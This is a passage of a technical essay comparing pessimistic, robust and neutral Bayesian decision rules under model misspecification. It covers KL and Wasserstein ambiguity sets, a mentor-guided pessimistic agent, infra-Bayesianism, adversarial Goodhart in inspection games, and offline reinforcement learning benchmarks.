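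Their rule always takes the lowest value, so it combines this fear with caution about which model to use. The agent prefers a sure payment to a gamble unless it can justify the gamble under every model in Q. Formenti works with a version that drops this requirement and allows other ways of combining the robust values. For example, averaging the two values in the table gives 0.04, so the agent narrowly accepts the option. This agent fears that both models are wrong but isn't pessimistic about which of them fits better.

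Formenti applies the rule to games, and one of his examples shows that the fear can change a choice even when the agent's model is correct. A player can take a sure 0.5 or an action that pays 1 if her opponent goes left and nothing if he goes right. She correctly believes that each move has a probability of one half, so both actions have a mean payoff of 0.5. If the adversary's penalty is the square of the change in probability, the risky action has a robust value of only 0.25, and she strictly prefers the sure payment. In standard game theory, she could randomize between the two actions in equilibrium, but with this fear she would not.

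Van Oosten and Wang explain why the agent needs to treat doubt about which model is right separately from doubt about whether any of them is. They give the agent a posterior over models, an attitude towards doubt among those models, and a separate fear of misspecification. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one model and the set of models the agent guards against shrinks around it, even if that model is wrong. The agent therefore becomes less cautious about which model to use, but the error shared by all the models remains.

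To guard against that error, Van Oosten and Wang surround each remaining model with all the distributions within a fixed KL divergence ε of it. If ε is at least the divergence between the truth and the closest model, the agent won't underestimate its losses in the long run. In the example, the closest model is the one with a 0.2% rate, so ε must be at least 0.0081. At that value, the worst distribution in the set gives the option a mean of exactly −1.01. But the designer would have to know the true rate to calculate the right ε.

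### Outcomes that a KL penalty cannot reach

If every model in Q gives the disaster zero probability, the truth is at infinite KL divergence from all of them, so no value of ε is large enough to include it. In a model where an option always yields 1, the option's robust value is 1 for every β, however small. But a disaster rate of just 0.1% in the model lowers that value to −1.66 at β = 50.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this among the well-known shortcomings of KL sets. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues make it an axiom, which requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two options that are certain to pay the same under every model in Q. She would therefore treat the option with the hidden disaster as a guaranteed payment of 1. Formenti finds the same limit in games. If a player is certain what her opponents will do, a KL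 penalty leaves her no other possibility to guard against, so she behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

Several other measures put the true distribution at a finite distance from the model that always predicts 1.

| Measure | Distance to the truth |
|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared divergence | infinite |
| KL with model and truth swapped | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.010 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2.01 |
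| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.014 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move. The Wasserstein distance multiplies that amount by how far it moves, here 0.01 × 201. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions. (The figure in the table assumes a version that treats payoffs of 1 and −200 as unrelated.)

A total variation set of radius δ gives the option a worst-case value of 1 − 201δ, so an agent with δ above 0.5% declines it. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that researchers often use a restricted version of these sets that excludes new outcomes by definition. Even the full version requires the designer to say how bad an outcome could be. If she allows for a loss of a million, a radius of 0.5% lowers the option's value to about −5,000. It lowers the value of every other option that could lead to such a loss by about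 as much, so it hardly affects their ranking. The set is useful mainly when the designer knows that some alternative, such as declining, is safe.

The Wasserstein distance can include more knowledge about which surprises are plausible. Suppose records of a machine with ten components show no failures, and the designer counts each failed component as a distance of 1. A radius of 0.01 then allows a 1% chance that one component fails but only a 0.1% chance that all ten fail together. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for yes-or-no events too rare to appear in the data. The protection depends on how well the designer judges distance. If one power cut could stop all ten components, treating that event as ten separate failures would make it seem far too unlikely.

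In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) build their sets with maximum mean discrepancy and replace the standard posterior with one that outliers affect less. In an illustration, they contaminated a normal sample with 20% outliers, which pulled the standard posterior away from the truth. A false distribution with too high a mean had an expected KL divergence of 0.17 from the model, against 0.42 for the true distribution, so any KL set large enough to include the true distribution also included the false one. With their method, the true distribution was closer, at 0.55 against 0.65, so a set could include it and exclude the false one. Their method also beat other robust methods at ordering stock and choosing investments with misspecified models.

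The outliers in that illustration were contamination, so it made sense to resist them. In the disaster example, a single payoff of −200 among fifty payoffs of 1 would also look like an outlier, but it would be the most important observation in the data. A designer has to know which kind of outlier she has before choosing the posterior.

### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid failures that its designers can't describe in advance. The agent has a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a positive prior probability. At every step it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

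Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, such as a trusted human, who can act in its place. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the reward that the mentor would earn. It hands over control if that reward exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

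Their safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time without the mentor:

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The ratio of the second model's prior probability to w is c. No evidence before E can change this ratio, because the two models' predictions are identical until then. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the second model in its set. Any action that would trigger E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or calls the mentor.

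The required β can be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β within one ten-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raises w to 0.5, β only has to be within one twenty-thousandth of 1.

The same selection rule helps in the disaster example if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses but has a low probability. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 5% probability to a disaster rate of 1% and a 95% probability to the option always paying 1. After fifty clean trials, the probability of the disaster hypothesis has fallen to 3.1%. The neutral agent values the option at 0.94 and takes it. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent keeps the disaster hypothesis in its set, values the option at −1.01 and declines. If the option is in fact safe, the pessimistic agent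 will keep turning down a payment of 1 until about 165 clean trials have accumulated. Someone else will have to run the remaining trials, because the agent won't take the option itself.

If the prior gives the truth zero probability, w is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter assume w is positive, and they argue that this assumption is harmless if the list contains every world-model a computer could simulate. But they acknowledge that their agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, so any agent engineers can build needs a shorter list, which might leave out the truth. The guarantee also covers only unprecedented actions. If the mentor has taken the risky option fifty times without harm, taking it again is not unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't protect against the remaining 1% risk.

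### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that are too small to model their whole environment. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can be precise about the parts of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent therefore needs only a set that contains the truth, rather than a complete description of it. It values a plan by its worst expected result within the set. If the world fits one of its sets, the goal is for the agent to learn to earn at least what that set guarantees.

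Suppose a coin lands heads on every even-numbered day. On odd-numbered days it follows a pattern too complicated for the agent to model, with heads half the time. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses, that heads has a 99% chance every day and that it has a 50% chance every day. The 99% hypothesis predicts so badly on odd days that the posterior settles on the 50% hypothesis. The agent then refuses to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads on an even day, although this bet always wins.

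An infra-Bayesian agent could use the hypothesis "at least 99% heads on even days, and anything on odd days". Nothing that happens on odd days can count against this hypothesis, and under it the bet is worth at least 0.99. In this example, the Bayesian can achieve the same by adding a hypothesis with separate probabilities for odd and even days. The argument for infra-Bayesianism is that the real world has too many interacting parts for her to describe every combination completely.

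In the disaster example, a hypothesis might say that the option pays 1 at least 98% of the time and otherwise pays anything down to −200. Its worst-case value is 0.98 − 4 = −3.02, so the agent declines. But a hypothesis that excludes large losses still misses the disaster, just as an ordinary one does, and a hypothesis that allows unlimited losses makes the agent reject every option it can't prove safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) finds that these agents do better in the worst case than classical agents that learn from rewards. The theory aims for worst-case robustness, so this result leaves open how the agents compare on average reward.

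### Bayesian replies, tested on the disaster

Bayesians have long known that their lists of hypotheses are incomplete. One remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, which reserves some probability for possibilities that nobody has thought of. To use it, the agent has to specify what the catch-all predicts and what the payoffs would be. If it predicts a 1% chance of losing 200 on each trial, the neutral agent will decline after fifty clean trials only if it gave the catch-all a prior probability of at least 62%. If it predicts a disaster half the time, fifty clean trials reduce its probability almost to zero.

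The designer could give the catch-all a larger loss. If the catch-all predicts a 1% chance of losing 10,000, the agent will decline once the catch-all's posterior probability is just over 1%. But the choice then depends on a loss the designer made up. The same catch-all would also count against every other option unless she had a reason to think this one was more dangerous. Total variation sets have the same difficulty.

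A wider prior works better. Suppose the agent considers every disaster rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After fifty clean trials, its expected rate is 1 in 52, or 1.9%, and the option's posterior mean is −2.87, so the neutral agent declines without any penalty. It would accept the option after 200 clean trials, but if the true rate is 1%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no disaster in that many trials.

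The result depends on the shape of the prior as well as its average. Suppose the agent's prior carries the same weight as one disaster in a hundred earlier trials. After fifty clean trials, the agent values the option at −0.34 and declines. A prior with the weight of a tenth of a disaster in ten trials also averages 1%, but after the same fifty clean trials the agent values the option at about 0.67 and accepts. A designer who wants to be safe has to consider how quickly clean trials should lower the agent's estimate of the risk.

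Both of these priors, and the ambiguity sets that lead the agent to decline, include a loss of 200 among the possible outcomes. A designer who has thought of the loss can therefore protect the agent with either a wider prior or a suitable set. Pessimism has the advantage here that it can protect the agent even when the disaster hypothesis has a probability of only a few percent. If nobody has thought of the loss, a neutral agent and a KL-robust agent both value the option at 1.

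In model checking, the analyst compares the data with the model's predictions and revises the model if the two disagree. This step goes beyond Bayes' rule and can reveal an outcome that nobody listed. It works well in the example with two disaster rates. The 0.1% hypothesis predicts about ten disasters in 10,000 trials, but the agent will have seen about a hundred.

The check detects the hidden disaster only after it has happened once. After fifty trials without a disaster, a model that always predicts 1 still fits the data perfectly, so the analyst finds nothing to revise. If she stops using the option after the first disaster, she collects an average of 99 payments of 1 and then loses 200, for a net loss of 101. A business that can survive this loss will learn from it and do much better than one that never checks its model. If the first disaster would bankrupt the business, the analyst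 needs to find the missing outcome beforehand, perhaps by studying accidents at similar firms or asking engineers how the equipment can fail.

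## What changes when someone is searching for the errors?

In the disaster example, the chance of losing 200 on a trial did not depend on how the agent made its choice. Tax inspectors have a harder problem because people respond to their rules. If an inspector announces that she will audit every expense claim above $1,000, people who pad their claims will start claiming $999. Even if her records show that claims just under $1,000 were nearly always honest, her rule will stop that from being true.

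### Errors that respond to the rule

In the example with spreadsheet slips, the best-scoring option out of a hundred usually scored so high because of a slip. But the slips were there before the search began, and they would have been the same however the option was chosen. An agent with the correct error model can therefore work out how good a high-scoring option is likely to be, however hard it searches. The same is usually true of a search over many language model answers.

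An opponent who knows the agent's rule can choose errors that exploit it. How the scores are generated then depends on the rule, so the agent can't calculate a correct posterior until it specifies which rule it will follow. If the agent changes its rule, a prior that was accurate can become badly wrong.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where an agent with different goals breaks the link between a regulator's metric and her goal. In their simplest model, the metric is the regulator's goal plus another quantity, X. The agent sees the metric, then selects for his own goal multiplied by X.

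Suppose an official ranks bids by the sum of their quality and polish. A broker handles all the bids, half of which come from his clients. He starts passing on only the polished bids from his clients and only the unpolished bids from everyone else. Half the bids she sees still come from clients, half are still polished, and polish is still unrelated to quality. But polished bids score higher, so every winner is now a client. If clients later overcharge by 2, her average loss rises from 1 to 2. Comparing the scores with her model won't reveal the problem, because the distribution of scores hasn't changed.

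### An inspection game

A smuggler brings in one load a day through a harbour or an airfield, and an inspector can check only one of the two. She stops the load if she checks the right site. A load that gets through does 3 units of damage at the harbour and 1 at the airfield. Suppose for now that the smuggler wants to do as much damage as possible and knows the inspector's rule. Her payoffs are:

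| | Smuggler uses harbour | Smuggler uses airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks harbour | 0 | −1 |
| Inspector checks airfield | −3 | 0 |

Her records show that smugglers have used the two sites equally often. If she treats this as a fixed belief, she expects to lose 0.5 a day by checking the harbour and 1.5 by checking the airfield, so she always checks the harbour. The smuggler then always uses the airfield, and she loses 1 a day. Another fixed belief wouldn't help. If she puts the chance of the harbour above 25%, she checks the harbour and loses 1 a day, and if she puts it below 25%, she checks the airfield and loses 3. Yet whatever she believes, she never expects to lose more than 0.75 a day.

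Learning from experience can make things worse. Suppose that each day she sets her belief to the share of past loads that came through the harbour, and the smuggler can work out where she will go. Whenever the share is above 25%, she checks the harbour, he uses the airfield, and the share falls. Once it drops below 25%, she checks the airfield, he uses the harbour, and the share rises. It settles around 25%, so she loses 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the other, an average of 1.5 a day.

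Her forecasts look accurate overall, since he uses the harbour a quarter of the time. But he never uses it on days when her forecast is slightly above 25%, and always does when it is slightly below. Calibrated learning, which Demski recommends for correcting predictable errors, has the same problem. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that a forecaster can't guarantee calibration against an opponent who sees each forecast first, unless she randomizes and he can't see the result. She doesn't need to randomize if the test is more lenient, for instance if she may give two nearby forecasts each day and only the closer one counts. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) also avoids randomization by weakening the calibration requirement. But even a good forecast of 25% doesn't protect an inspector who then goes to a predictable site.

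### Two routes to the same rule

Under the maximin rule, the inspector chooses the plan with the best worst case. If she checks the harbour with probability p, she loses 3(1 − p) a day on average when the smuggler uses the harbour and p when he uses the airfield. These losses are equal at p = 75%, where she loses an average of 0.75 a day whatever he does. Without randomizing, she can only guarantee a loss of at most 1 a day.

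Tossing a coin between options never helps against a fixed belief, but it helps here because the smuggler has to pick a site before he knows where she will be. If he learned the result of her draw each morning, she would lose 1.5 a day under the 75% rule and would do better to check the harbour every time. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where announcing that you will play rock is a bad idea but announcing that you will play each move with equal probability does no harm.

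A neutral Bayesian can find the 75% rule without pessimism. She treats each value of p as an option and predicts how the smuggler will respond. Below 75% he will use the harbour, and she expects to lose 3(1 − p). Above 75% he will use the airfield, and she expects to lose p. Her expected loss is therefore smallest at 75%, where it is 0.75.

Her calculation differs from the one with a fixed belief in a single term. Write d for her rule, a for his action and u(d, a) for her payoff. With a fixed belief π, she maximizes the sum over a of

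π(a) × u(d, a)

When he responds to her rule, she has to replace π(a) with p(a | d), the probability of each action given the rule. No fixed prior can substitute for p(a | d). Under the least favourable prior, which puts the harbour at 25%, she expects to lose 0.75 whatever she does, so she has no reason to randomize.

The Bayesian and maximin rules agree here because the smuggler gains exactly what the inspector loses, knows her rule but not her draw, and responds as well as he can. The worst case is therefore also the correct prediction. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) applies this classic result about two-player zero-sum games to rival taxi firms.

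An agent with a set of priors can plan for the worst case before or after it sees the evidence. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) helps explain the difference by modeling the agent as playing against a bookie, who picks the distribution from the set. The agent's equilibrium strategy is to plan in advance if the bookie picks before the evidence arrives, and to wait if the bookie picks afterwards. A designer has little basis for choosing between these procedures unless there is an actual opponent, in which case the choice can depend on when the opponent acts.

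### Demski's case for mixed strategies

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require mixed strategies, which randomize. His main example is quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans and picks at random from, say, the top 10% by proxy score, instead of taking the highest-scoring plan. No plan is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was under the original distribution.

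Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 is a trap that an opponent has designed to get the highest possible score. An agent that draws 10,000 plans and takes the best one has a 63% chance of choosing a trap. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans has a 0.1% chance. Demski likes that a designer who is more certain of the utility function can safely use a smaller top fraction. However, the protection depends on traps staying rare. If the opponent raises the share of traps to one in 100, the quantilizer will choose one 10% of the time.

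Demski suggests that the opponent could be a hypothesis rather than a person, because a search through a rich enough set of hypotheses could turn up one that is itself an optimizer with other goals. He also thinks of robustness as doing well against any strategy, so game theory can be useful even when nobody is attacking. He concedes that this reasoning more or less fits within the Bayesian approach, but he objects that the simple argument, in which an agent represents its uncertainty and then maximizes, leaves it out.

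### The Bayesian reply and its price

Bayesians have long treated games as ordinary decisions. In *Bayesian Thought in Early Modern Detective Stories*, Kadane (2009) explains that his main uncertainty in a game is what the other player will do, so he assigns probabilities to the other player's actions and maximizes expected utility. His example is a schoolboy in an Edgar Allan Poe story who guesses whether other boys are holding an odd or even number of marbles. The maximin strategy is to guess at random, which breaks even on average. The boy instead judges how cunning each opponent is, and wins all the marbles in the school.

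The inspector can take advantage of predictable opponents in the same way. Suppose some smugglers don't know her rule and still use both sites equally often. If she always checks the harbour, she loses 0.5 a day against them and 1 against the informed ones. With the 75% rule, she loses 0.75 against either. She should always check the harbour if more than half the smugglers are uninformed. If she thinks 70% are, she expects to lose 0.65 instead of 0.75, but she loses 1 if all of them turn out to know the rule.

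In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) develop this approach into a general method. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's aims, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, simulates his decision many times, and chooses the defence with the highest expected utility. The simulations also cover the possibility that he isn't maximizing anything.

Defenders of robust methods reply that the method needs a good model of the opponent, who may be hiding the facts it depends on. If the opponent can't see the defence, the analyst also has to model what he expects her to do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects of him. Banks and colleagues recommend stopping this reasoning when the analyst has no more information and using a non-informative distribution for whatever remains. That may be reasonable, but the calculation then rests on a prior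 the analyst can't defend.

### Opponents with aims of their own

Maximin can be too cautious when the opponent isn't trying to do harm. Suppose the smuggler only wants to get his load through and earns the same at either site, so he uses whichever site she checks less often. If she checks the harbour 51% of the time, he uses the airfield and she loses 0.51 a day. Under the 75% rule, he also uses the airfield, but she loses 0.75 a day.

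*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets that an attacker finds equally attractive. Catching him is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. The maximin plan covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees her an average of about 0.55. If she instead covers them almost equally but leaves the third slightly more exposed, he attacks the third and she gets nearly 1 on average.

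The more profitable plan relies on small differences. In the smuggling example, suppose the harbour earns the smuggler 5% more than the inspector thinks. If she checks the harbour 51% of the time, he will now prefer it, and her loss jumps from 0.51 to 1.47. A Bayesian inspector can allow for this without adding a penalty. If she thinks his earnings at the harbour could be anywhere from 20% below to 20% above those at the airfield, with every value equally likely, her best rule is to check the harbour about 55% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.55. Checking it 75% of the time raises her expected loss by 0.20, but keeps her loss at 0.75 even if she has completely misunderstood him. Whether that protection is worth the higher expected loss depends on how well she knows his business.

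Security agencies have had to make such judgements. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on these games to randomize checkpoints and dog patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the deployed games aren't zero-sum and defenders generally don't know an attacker's exact utilities. They also prove that in many such games, including the airport's, the best plan to commit to when the attacker is watching is also an equilibrium strategy when he can't watch. The police therefore need to know less about what the attacker can see, but their plan still depends on knowing his utilities.

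### Can an opponent manipulate the uncertainty itself?

An agent that penalizes uncertain options relies on being more uncertain when its estimates are poor. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested whether this holds for inputs chosen to fool the model. They trained a small Bayesian neural network to recognize handwritten digits, then showed it a mixture of digits and letters. The network was usually more uncertain about the letters, so discarding the most uncertain images left mostly digits and gave high accuracy.

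Small changes to the images, designed to raise the network's uncertainty about digits and lower it for letters, nearly erased the difference between the two. Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. With the uncertain images discarded, accuracy on the rest was much lower than before the changes, whatever share was kept. A penalty based on this uncertainty would have offered little protection. The network had only an approximate posterior, so the experiment doesn't show that exact Bayesian reasoning would fail in the same way, but most practical systems have approximate posteriors too.

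*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), by the same researchers, tests a remedy that adds a probability model of the attacker. Under the strongest attack, an unprotected network's accuracy at recognising digits fell from 96% to 6%. When a network was trained against a varied mix of possible attacks, accuracy fell only from 97% to 70%, but the mix included the kinds of attack used in the test, so its model of the attacker was roughly right. Another version learned its own model of the attacker without assuming a particular strategy, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 60%. With conventional worst-case training, accuracy fell from 87% to 14%, but that training had prepared the network only for a weaker attack. The comparison therefore favours modelling a range of attackers over preparing for a single weak one, but it doesn't show how a stronger worst-case method would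 have done.

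## Does pessimism beat a neutral Bayesian agent when the data are fixed?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the most reward, usually by trying them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead choose a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) before it acts, using only a fixed set of records of what someone else did and what reward followed. For example, a hospital might want to learn a dosing policy from old patient files because testing doses at random would be dangerous.

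The fixed data leave most actions untried in most situations, so the agent has to extrapolate, and a search for the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Most designers deal with this by penalizing uncertain or unfamiliar actions. If the neutral Bayesian's argument holds in practice, an agent with a good enough posterior should do as well without the penalty. Researchers can test this because their benchmarks let them run the finished policy in the true environment.

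### The case for a penalty

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, work out how errors in the estimates lead to bad choices. Write V* for the true value of the best option. An agent that takes the option with the highest score falls short of V* by at most

min over a of (V* − U_a) + max over a of (U_a − V_a)

The minimum is small if at least one good option has a fair score, but the maximum is small only if no option's score is much too high. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while underestimates do little harm unless they affect every good option. Penalizing uncertain options produces more underestimates but fewer overestimates, which lowers the bound if the records cover at least one good option well.

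Their example has 1,000 options, called arms. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.99, and the data include 10,000 pulls of it. Each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.01, and the data include one pull of each. About ten of these will have paid off on their only pull, so their average is a perfect 1. An agent that trusts raw averages picks one of them and earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each average avoids this mistake.

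Shrinkage avoids it too. A Bayesian who initially considers every payout rate equally likely gives an arm with one success in one pull a posterior mean of 2/3, so she picks the first arm without any penalty. But if the first arm pays only 60% of the time, 2/3 is higher, and she picks an arm worth 0.01. She could correct her prior, since only about ten of the 999 single pulls paid off. But one pull per arm isn't enough to tell whether every arm pays 1% of the time or one arm in a hundred always pays. An arm with a lone success is worth 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. The pessimist takes the well-tried arm either way. A Bayesian who considers both cases does the same, unless she gives the second a probability of about 60% or more.

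Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks resemble their example, because each combination of actions is a separate policy and most policies are bad. Even a grid of 64 squares with four moves per square has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, policies. They tested agents on such a grid and on four simplified Atari games. Agents without a penalty did well on records of random play and badly on records of near-expert play. Penalized agents matched the near-expert and improved somewhat on more varied records. In Freeway, however, the penalized agent barely improved on the recorded play, while the unpenalized one was nearly optimal with moderately varied records.

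The unpenalized agents were not Bayesian, though. On the grid, the agent assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to any action missing from its records, whereas a Bayesian would have used the prior mean. The experiments show that a penalty beats raw estimates, but a neutral Bayesian wouldn't use raw estimates.

### Worst cases do not single out pessimism

Theorists often justify the penalty by its performance in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this standard doesn't favour pessimism. They study rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

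average recorded reward + α/√n

where n is the number of times the arm appears in the records. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and with α = 0 it trusts the averages. They prove that all of these rules are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided α stays within a certain distance of zero. In other words, a rule's largest expected regret over all possible problems is about as small as any rule can make it.

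Suppose the data contain 10,000 pulls of arm A and four of arm B, and each reward has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected loss of three rules.

| α | B is 0.3 better than A | B is 0.3 worse than A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Every rule does badly on some problem, because four records are too few to show whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. Across gaps of all sizes, the largest expected loss is about 0.085 for the neutral agent (α = 0) and 0.25 for the other two. The pessimist's worst case is about three times the neutral agent's, but more records of B would shrink both at the same rate, and the theorem ignores constant factors such as this one.

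No rule is best on every problem, because no rule can favour both arms at once. In the table, the neutral rule loses almost five times as much as the pessimistic rule if B is worse, and almost five times as much as the optimistic rule if B is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with enough records, for any rule there is a problem on which some other minimax optimal rule does better by as large a factor as one likes.

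Pessimism does better than neutrality or optimism when we divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. Suppose each arm's true value lies within a known margin of its recorded average, and the pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower limit. That arm is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least the best arm's lower limit, which is at least the best arm's true value minus twice its margin. The pessimist's regret is therefore at most twice the best arm's margin, which depends only on how well the records cover that arm. A neutral or optimistic agent can be misled by any badly recorded arm, so its regret can be far larger than the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value would suggest.

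But under this criterion, a pessimist is also not faulted for missing the best arm when the records hardly cover it. Whether that matters depends on who made the records. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the records included the best or tenth-best arm often and the others rarely. Optimism did best when they included the best arm, or the ten best, only a few times and the rest more often. With two arms, each approach won on half the problems. When Xiao and colleagues chose at random which arms to record often, pessimism won on a growing share of problems as they added arms. For optimism to win, the records must cover the bad arms and miss the good ones, which rarely happens by chance.

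The neutral rule in these simulations used raw averages, so they don't show how a rule with shrinkage would have done. A Bayesian can also learn from how often each option appears in the data. If a competent doctor prescribed one drug 10,000 times and another four times, the counts are evidence that the first drug is better. A prior that takes this into account will favour the first drug without a pessimism penalty.

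Aouali and colleagues proved that the greedy rule earns the highest average reward under a correct prior. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, show that a Bayesian agent can also share pessimism's main advantage, which is that it needs good data only on the best policy. Their simplest agent draws one model of the environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for that model. If the posterior is correct, the drawn model and the true environment have the same distribution given the data, so the chosen policy and the best policy have the same lower confidence bound on average. Since the chosen policy is almost always worth at least its lower bound, its average regret is at most about the average gap between the best policy's true value and the best policy's lower bound.

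Uehara and Sun call this implicit pessimism, although the agent never subtracts a penalty. Its guarantee is weaker than the pessimistic agent's in one way, because it holds on average over the prior rather than for every possible environment. Their more practical agent draws a new model at each training step and improves its policy slightly in that model. The models' predictions differ for untried actions, so the policy can't keep exploiting any one model's errors.

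### A neutral agent that keeps learning

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built a neutral Bayesian agent for much larger problems. They call it NEUBAY. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

E_m[J(π, m)]

where m is a model of the environment drawn from the posterior, and J(π, m) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that model, with later rewards discounted. A worst-case method would replace the average over models with a minimum. The policy can take account of everything that has happened so far in an episode, so the agent can keep learning after training ends, an ability called test-time adaptation.

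Ni and colleagues first illustrate this with two arms. An agent has 1,000 records of an arm that gives a reward of 1 half the time, no records of the other arm, and 100 pulls at test time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always pulls the familiar arm. The neutral agent briefly tries the unfamiliar arm, then keeps whichever seems better. The neutral agent earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar arm was worse, and much more when that arm was better.

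Trying an unfamiliar arm helps when the agent can use what it learns in later pulls. Suppose every payout rate is equally likely for the unfamiliar arm. Its posterior mean is then 0.5, the same as the familiar arm's, so an agent with only one pull gains nothing by choosing it. With 100 pulls, the agent could try the unfamiliar arm ten times, keep it if at least six pulls pay off, and otherwise go back to the familiar arm. This plan earns about 60 on average, compared with 50 for always pulling the familiar arm. A donor making a single grant, or an engineer choosing one design, has no later choice to improve.

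The penalized agent was also handicapped because it could never reduce its penalty by learning more. The penalty depended on how much models trained on the old records disagreed, and pulling the unfamiliar arm at test time didn't change those models. A pessimistic agent that updated its uncertainty during the test might have explored a little.

### Long rollouts in simulated robots

For larger tasks, nobody can compute the exact posterior. NEUBAY approximates it with an ensemble of 100 neural networks. All of them learn to predict the next state and reward from the same records, but each starts with different random weights. The agent practises in imagined episodes, called rollouts. For each rollout, it draws one network at random, starts from a recorded situation and uses that network's predictions throughout.

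When a rollout stops after H steps, the agent still needs an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. It values the rollout at

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where the r's are imagined rewards, γ is the discount factor and Q is the agent's own estimate of everything after step H. Q is the most dangerous part. The policy favours actions for which Q is high, and in unfamiliar situations Q may be high only by mistake. Designers usually stop after 1 to 20 steps, because errors in the predicted states build up, and then rely on a penalty to keep Q from growing too large.

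Ni and colleagues instead make the rollouts longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. To slow the buildup of errors, they normalize the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. They also stop a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Typical rollouts then run for 64 to 512 steps.

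NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets from simulated robots that run, handle objects or navigate mazes. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best penalized or otherwise conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

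(For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column covers only methods that also learn a model of the environment.)

Ni and colleagues consider NEUBAY comparable to the leading conservative methods overall. This is fair for the first row but generous for the others, especially the mazes. NEUBAY achieved the highest average score yet on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. For example, it raised the best score on one set of records from a mediocre walking robot from 95.5 to 106.4.

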